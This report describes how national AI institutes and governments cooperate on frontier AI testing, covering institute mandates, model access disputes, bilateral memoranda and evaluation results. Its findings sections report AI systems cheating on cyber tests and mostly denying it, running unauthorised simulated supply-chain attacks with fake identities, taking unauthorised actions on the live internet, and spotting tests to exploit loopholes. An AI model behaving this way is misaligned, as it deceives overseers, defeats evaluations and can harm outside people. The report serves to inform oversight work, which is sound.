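# International coalitions for advanced AI safety: how governments and national AI institutes work together

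## What these coalitions are and why governments form them

Governments form international coalitions for advanced AI safety to share the work of understanding and reducing the risks of the most capable AI systems. National institutes, which are government bodies that test or study advanced AI, do most of the technical work. Britain set up the first in 2023. Other governments followed, and they have since linked their institutes through two-country agreements, a ten-member network, a shared research fund and a series of summits and declarations. The companies that build the models and a few civil-society groups have joined some of these arrangements. Very little of this is legally binding, and neither the United States nor China has signed the main declarations of autumn 2026.

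### The basic terms

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as ranking search results. Because newer models keep overtaking older ones, an agreement about "frontier models" covers different systems each year without anyone amending it. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. For instance, they can create files, act on websites or hand part of a job to other agents.

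Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, without harmful side effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the first AI summit, notes that the intentions can also be those of a particular community or of society as a whole. Governments can therefore agree that models should be aligned and still disagree about whose intentions they should follow.

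Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A badly aligned model that its operators can still switch off does not meet that definition. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by 22 leaders, cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such incidents are warnings of loss of control rather than cases of it, as long as someone can still shut the system down.

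An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can find exploitable flaws in software, whether it deceives its users, or whether they can talk it into answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model's release, when the developer can still delay the release or add protections. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models would do so.

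Such tests have also become harder to trust. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. An institute that cannot overcome this problem has little to offer its partners, which is one reason so much of the cooperation concerns measurement methods.

### What governments mean by "safety" and "security"

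Engineers and ministers use "safety" and "security" differently. In the engineering sense, which Bengio and colleagues follow, a safe AI system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and a secure one withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. Ministers usually use "AI security" more broadly, to mean the dangers that AI poses to national security and its use in crime.

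On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated the new name as a significant change of approach. But ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this, which kept loss of control among the government's stated concerns.

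The American change went further. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI, to distinguish it from Canada's institute, which has the same initials). Under the mandate in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of American adversaries and the state of international competition. The mandate does not mention loss of control, but the risks it lists are only examples and do not exclude it. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. That reading fits the American mandate better than Meyer's headline fits the British one.

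Canada has kept "safety" in its institute's name but still works closely with the British institute. An institute's mandate is a better guide to what it will test than its name is.

### Why one country cannot do the work alone

The strongest models come from companies in very few countries, above all the United States. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. Most governments therefore have no direct authority over the companies whose products worry them. The European Union can set terms for anyone who wants to sell in its large market. A smaller country has less bargaining power and mostly has to ask developers if it wants to see a model before release.

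Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) argue that mid-sized economies therefore face two bad options. They can adopt foreign frontier systems and depend on the states that control them, which may restrict the service or keep the best capabilities for themselves. Or they can limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The researchers favour a different kind of coalition, in which these countries pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models of their own. That would be a far larger undertaking than anything the institutes do together. Joint testing gives countries more information about the foreign systems they depend on, but does not make them less dependent.

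Governments also form coalitions because AI models cross borders easily. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and AI companies agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Tests of hacking ability support this view. The AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If this pattern held, a government that persuaded every company on its own soil to withhold a dangerous hacking skill would have roughly half a year before anyone in the world could download a model with similar abilities. The figures cover only cyber abilities, and the lag may differ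 in biology or other fields.

Skilled testers are also scarce. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to top models. Few governments could assemble such a team, because AI companies want to hire the same people. Cooperation lets governments pool different strengths. The agreement in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) combines Canadian strength in AI research with British experience in testing. It includes regular exchanges on evaluation methods and a promise to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Countries with no testers have a more basic need, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control asked that states in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

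Some duplication is worthwhile, however, because two institutes that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes, which a single shared laboratory could not do. Ten institutes waste effort when each builds its own version of the same test and they cannot compare the results.

The most sensitive reason is business. Each government fears that if it alone demands strict testing, investment and new products will go elsewhere. Economists call the result a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes everyone to keep cutting precautions. Common standards ease this fear because no member becomes a more expensive place to operate by being stricter than the rest, and a company can hope to prepare one set of evidence instead of a separate set for each country. Britain and Canada say they want interoperable standards for this kind of mutual recognition. The signers in Paris, including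 several large AI companies, put a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" first among their points of consensus, which is at least as much a business request as a safety one.

This logic applies only among a coalition's members, though. A common standard among middle powers (countries with diplomatic and economic weight that are neither the United States nor China) does nothing about competition from those two countries, which have the leading developers. The fear of losing business can also discourage a government from cooperating. In the same mandate, the U.S. Department of Commerce instructs US CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The United States was a founding member of the network of institutes, so one of the network's partners has orders to resist some of what the others might want.

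### The kinds of arrangement

Governments have mostly chosen forms of cooperation that commit them to little. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is typical of agreements between two countries, "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", and everything in it depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) qualifies each of its four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what it will share.

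A treaty is the exception, and its slow progress helps explain why governments choose weaker forms of cooperation. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes its convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, and the Union is not a member state of the Council. More than two years after the first signatures, the convention therefore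 still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Frontier models have gone through several generations in that time, and testing them is not the convention's main purpose.

However, voluntary promises can become binding. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of these practices into legal requirements, although most risk management was still voluntary.

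| Arrangement | What it binds members to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-country memorandum | Normally nothing in law. The two sides state what they intend to share or explore. | UK–Norway joint statement of intent, November 2026 |
| Network of institutes | Nothing in law. Each member takes part in the research and testing it considers appropriate. | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ten members at its launch in November 2024 |
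| Pooled fund | The money or computing time that each funder has pledged. Grant terms bind the researchers. | The Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads |
| Summit declaration | A shared description of the problem, sometimes with a follow-up task. No penalty for ignoring it. | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
| Company commitments | Public promises by developers that no law enforces. | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 |
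| Leaders' declaration | Political support for a set of demands, many of them addressed to others. | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 |
| Treaty | Legal duties, but only for parties that ratify and only once the treaty is in force. | Council of Europe convention on AI, first signatures September 2024, not yet in force |

### Timeline

- **November 2023, Bletchley Park:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, where governments sign the Bletchley Declaration.
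- **May 2024, Seoul:** Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments declare their intention to cooperate on AI safety science.
- **November 2024, San Francisco:** Nine countries and the European Commission launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- **February 2025, Paris:** France hosts the AI Action Summit.
- **December 2025, San Diego:** The network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with no "safety" in its name.
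- **February 2026, New Delhi:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley.
- **September 2026, UN General Assembly:** Norway and Finland launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- **November 2026, Paris:** Governments and AI companies sign the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

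## Setting up a national institute

Governments need test results before they can pool them, so most of this cooperation starts with a national institute. Its founders have to decide where in government it belongs, whether it will study AI or regulate it, and how to hire and pay its testers. They also need access to models, most of which belong to American firms. Getting access has turned out to be the hardest part, because either the firm or the US government can refuse it.

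### Where the institute sits and what its job is

Britain made AISI a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This keeps the testers close to ministers and to the government's security specialists. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of AISI's hardest hacking test, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Being part of a ministry also exposes the institute to politics, since ministers can rename or redirect it.

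The United States placed its institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that develops measurement standards with industry. Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre, and South Korea to a state electronics research institute. France's institute, INESIA, links the national cybersecurity agency with existing public laboratories and is not a new legal entity. Using an existing organisation lets a small country start quickly with people it already employs, though work on frontier models may remain secondary to their other duties.

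Most of these bodies do research or coordinate the work of others, and only the EU AI Office is a regulator. A decent argument for keeping research and regulation apart is that a company will more readily show an unfinished model to testers who cannot fine it, though this only helps if the company is willing to show the model at all.

The money in the table is what governments announced at or near launch, over different periods, so the sums are not directly comparable.

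| Body | Founded | Home and main job | Power over developers | Staff or money announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Science ministry. Tests frontier models and studies safeguards | None. Companies share models voluntarily | Over 100 technical staff. Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) | Announced November 2023 | NIST. Tests models, helps industry write voluntary standards, assesses rivals' AI | None of its own | $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
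| EU: AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission. Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information and access, and fine companies | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency. Coordinates ministries and writes testing guidance | None | – |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University. Research and testing methods | None | S$50 million for the host centre in 2022 |
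| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation ministry. Runs and funds research | None | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Testing, research and policy support | None of its own. The science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | About 30 staff planned |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Defence and security secretariat and economy ministry. Coordinates existing bodies | None | Staff of the member bodies |
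| India: AI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission. A hub with partner universities and laboratories | None | About ₹20 crore for the mission's safety work |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Industry department. Testing, and advice to existing regulators | None | A$29.9 million |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when the Network began in November 2024 | Government officials take part in the Network | None | – |

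A country does not need a laboratory to join the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya. Australia was a member for a year before it announced its own institute. India has announced an institute but is not on the list.

### Hiring, pay and equipment

By February 2024 AISI had brought in 23 researchers in about four months, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May it had more than 30 researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it did this on salaries below those in the private sector. In 2025 its job adverts offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance on top of an ordinary civil-service salary, which is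 high pay for a British official but modest for a senior AI researcher.

The institute therefore recruits in other ways, such as by offering computing resources and the chance to work on models before anyone else outside the developer has seen them. An institute that lost this early access would have less to test and would probably also find it harder to keep its testers.

Model usage is a small part of the cost of testing. In AISI's hardest hacking test, a typical successful run cost $168, so a dozen runs come to around $2,000, but designing, building and securing the test took five months. A new institute can save some of this labour by using Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI released publicly in April 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes already use it, including the American one. In June 2026, AISI made more of its research software public.

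### How a model reaches the testers

Access to a developer's models begins with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a new research memorandum in December 2025. In May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's ability to cope with AI. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the American institute made similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated the agreements they made in 2024. These agreements set out how the two sides will work together, but they do not entitle the institute to every new model, as AISI discovered in September 2026.

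Next, the developer gives the testers a pre-release version, often with its safeguards switched off. For example, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers OpenAI models without the protections that would normally block hacking requests. With those protections on, testers may measure how well the filter works rather than what the model can do for somebody who gets around it. Results from tests without safeguards therefore overstate what an ordinary user could achieve.

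The version can also change during testing. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). It did better and became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A pre-deployment result can therefore be out of date before the public sees the model.

Testers have little time with a new model. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it within about a week. Testers cannot design a five-month test in four days, so an institute has to have its tests ready before the model arrives. It also has to let the model work for a long time, because AISI has found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the limit on computing power. An evaluation with too little time or computing power can therefore miss a dangerous ability.

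AISI then reports its findings to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead as planned. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI cannot block a release, so its findings affect one only if the developer acts on them.

The last step is publication, and the institute has some discretion over what to publish and when. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 1 December, after the launch, as a summary and a technical report. AISI kept its 2025 measurements of open-weight models internal until July 2026. Other governments that rely on the institute's public work may therefore learn of a danger only once the model is in use, which is one reason they want agreements for sharing findings privately.

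### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office has legal powers over AI developers, while AISI relies on their voluntary cooperation. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the office, require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these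 rules since 2 August 2026.

However, these powers apply only to companies that put models on the EU market, and they do not give officials a general right to test a model before its release. If a developer offers its strongest model only to American organisations, the office has little to enforce.

Access to new models can be slow for European officials, despite the size of the European market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and cannot use its powers, so this case did not test the AI Act.

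### What AISI has found

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI based its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag for open-weight models on two kinds of hacking test. In the first, each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the second, the models attacked The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. The attack requires stringing together 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

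DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, falling below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new. The headline estimate therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek. AISI treats the range as the weaker evidence and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not work hard to get their best performance. The estimate also does not imply that open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

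Price may matter as much as the delay. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks.

Closed models have improved quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. It also finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI tracks this progress by the length of the tasks models can do, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it had cut the estimate to 4.7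 months for tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, and later models improved faster than that trend.

AISI intended its newest range, Zero Energy, to last. In its earlier ranges, it had planted a vulnerable route for models to discover. It planted none in Zero Energy, whose network followed many practices that security experts recommend.

| OpenAI model | Solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
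| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. It also left AISI with a problem, because the institute can't tell which model is more dangerous from a test that every new model passes.

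Hacking is the best-documented part of the work, which also covers chemistry and biology. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI found that models beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in both fields, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed.

Some of the more worrying results concern models' behaviour rather than their skill. In July 2026 AISI looked for cheating on its cyber tasks in five frontier models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September AISI tested whether models would attempt a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks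 in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Nobody had authorised the attacks, which never left the simulation.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an earlier test, a routine evaluation between 25 and 28 July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper counts 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs.

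AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did for cyber tests, and had switched off the model's safeguards. It has since ended that practice and tightened the security of its tests. A new institute should probably adopt these precautions before running similar tests, since testing a model without its safeguards can itself be dangerous.

### The new names and the work behind them

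AISI continued its work on loss of control after the British government renamed it in February 2025. Within months it published a set of tests for whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help, and research on how to keep control of AI agents that may not be aligned. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage safety research. The institute also expanded its work on crime, with new projects on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It continued to research how chatbots persuade people and inform voters, although the government had said that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech.

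NIST now says that US CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", language that would have been odd for the old safety institute. One result is more attention to Chinese models, including an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking capabilities that the American and British institutes published together in July 2026. The American institute still tests American models too. It had agreements with two developers under its old name and with five by May 2026.

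### What the American measures of 2026 did to access abroad

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary process in which developers would share powerful new models with the government 30 days before wider release. The order said that this would not become a licensing regime. Late that month OpenAI's executives said that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But the administration had already begun to decide who could use new models.

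It did so first with export controls. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it was concerned that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew both models. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that, about two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

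The controls on Fable 5 ended in July, but the administration's informal influence continued. That month, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, officials met technology companies to settle a review process. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it would cover only closed models, so open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt.

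AISI lost access on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never before bypassed the British institute ahead of a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) described fears of growing protectionism among American developers in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release days earlier.

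On 24 September Politico reported a more general restriction. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days earlier. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an American official justified the request by saying that the models came from American companies and the government wanted to secure its own systems first. The official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not always prevent British testing, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished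 testing that model by then.

The administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give AISI early access. OpenAI's next flagship model reached the institute before release, in November.

Almost none of this required the June order. The export controls relied on other powers, and the rest were requests that companies chose to follow. Other governments therefore had no rule to appeal to when access stopped, and they still have none now that it has resumed.

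### Whether goodwill is enough

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, because it cannot compel companies to share models and the companies' goodwill has become uncertain. They note that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, with nearly six weeks between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the news that the White House had changed its mind.

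One proposal is that AISI should depend less on early access to models. It could, for example, set standards for the private firms that test AI systems and help the government buy their services. It could also study how to verify claims about AI and how to trace what AI agents do. These jobs seem useful, but they would not replace pre-deployment testing, because the government would still not know what a new model can do before its release.

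Others were harsher when Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that waits for volunteers "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing.

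The Next Web argued for calm because withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, and said the next launch would show which it was. The next launches weakened this argument, since the White House request followed within weeks, but the November launch supported it. AISI's access therefore looks neither lost nor secure. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, since a respected outside tester confirmed its rating of a model that many people would find alarming.

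Compulsory testing would solve only part of the problem. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a reason to turn down an informal American request like the one in September. But it could not make a company break an American export ban, and it would not cover a model that the company does not sell in Britain, as with Mythos 5.1. The EU's stronger powers have the same gap.

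Without early access, AISI could still test closed models after their release, with the safeguards on, as any other customer can. It could also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. If open-weight models do trail the leading closed ones by an estimated 4 to 7 months, testing them would reveal roughly what the closed models could do about half a year earlier. AISI would still learn a good deal, but too late to warn the developer before release, and it would have less to offer the other governments that share their findings with it.

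## Making a two-country agreement and sharing sensitive findings

Other governments benefit from an institute's tests only if the institute is allowed to share its findings. Published reports often come late and leave out the most dangerous details, so governments arrange to share the rest privately, usually in pairs. Two governments can agree more quickly than ten, and close allies will tell each other things they would keep from a larger group. The two governments normally write down the terms in a memorandum of understanding, a signed but usually non-binding statement of how they will cooperate.

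### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on 20 May 2024, six months before Canada launched its institute. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), they said they would create ways to share testing expertise, arrange secondments (temporary staff postings) and share computing resources. AISI would give Canada part of its priority access to Britain's public computing facilities for AI, for joint research. The two governments also planned to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

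They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office listed three areas of work. The first is security standards, where the two countries will collaborate on interoperable standards and choose subjects for later work on common international ones.

The second area is information sharing. Britain and Canada will "enhance" their arrangements, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two governments will also exchange lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.

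The third area is technical cooperation, which includes regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to evaluate them. It also covers staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but the governments promised only to explore these.

The commitment to regular exchanges is the firmest part of the agreement, because an outsider could at least ask whether the meetings took place. A promise to "enhance" something is hard to break, and a promise to collaborate on a standard does not oblige anyone to finish or adopt it. Officials could keep the promise to explore coordinated evaluations by discussing the idea once and dropping it.

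The renewal promises less on staffing than the governments did in 2024, when they said they would put measures in place for secondments. The announcement also no longer mentions shared computing resources or a memorandum. Some of this may now be routine and not need announcing. The clearest result with a stated sum is a $1 million partnership to fund alignment research, which Canada's institute signed with AISI in July 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

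### What goes into a memorandum

The British and Canadian announcements are short. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is a better guide to the detailed terms because it contains the full text.

Australia and Canada's agreement begins with a list of things the two countries "may" do together, such as exchanging information on risks and evaluations, developing testing tools, studying deepfakes and swapping staff. None of these has a deadline, but each country has 30 days to name the officials in charge, and the two have 180 days to agree on a joint workplan. These may be the most useful clauses in the document, because an agreement is easy to forget when ministers change if nobody in particular is responsible for it.

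Neither country pays the other or has to spend anything extra. They settle disputes by talking and cannot take them to court. Either country can leave the agreement with six months' notice. They will handle any intellectual property questions from joint work in separate contracts.

The memorandum's confidentiality rules are fairly loose. Each side should treat what it receives as confidential. A side that wants to pass something on has to try to give reasonable notice and tell the recipient that the material is confidential, but the text does not clearly require it to get the other side's consent. These rules would be a poor basis for sharing a working method of attack. The memorandum does not authorize sharing classified information, so the two governments need another way to do that.

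Britain and Australia made their agreement in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and risks and on good testing practice. Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks* adds that the agreement prepares the way for staff exchanges. Britain's statement with Norway in November covers much more, including computing infrastructure and military AI, but the Cabinet Office says the ministers only "committed to explore" each area.

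| Agreement | What the two sides said they would do | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK–US, April 2024 | Develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test, share information | Staff exchanges |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Share expertise and computing resources, put measures in place for secondments | A memorandum of understanding |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Name officials within 30 days, agree on a workplan within 180 | Every area of cooperation |
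| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Share information and testing practice, do research | Staff exchanges |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Work on standards, improve information sharing, hold regular technical exchanges | Staff exchanges, coordinated evaluations |
| UK–Norway, November 2026 | Keep ministers in regular contact | Every area of cooperation |

Most of these agreements mention staff exchanges but usually leave them undecided. An institute that lends out one of its few good testers has to manage without that person. Only Britain and the United States committed to a specific number of joint tests, and they kept that commitment.

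### The British-American memorandum and its joint tests

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. The US Department of Commerce said in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the two institutes would work "seamlessly" together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop common methods, infrastructure and procedures for evaluations, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information across all their work, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. Contracts could limit this sharing because a developer that gives one institute early access could make secrecy a condition. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also listed shared access to models among the aims.

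The institutes soon went further than they had promised and tested models before release, starting with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a summary and a technical report four weeks after it.

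The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, in the same areas except safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

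| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving an AI model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
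| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

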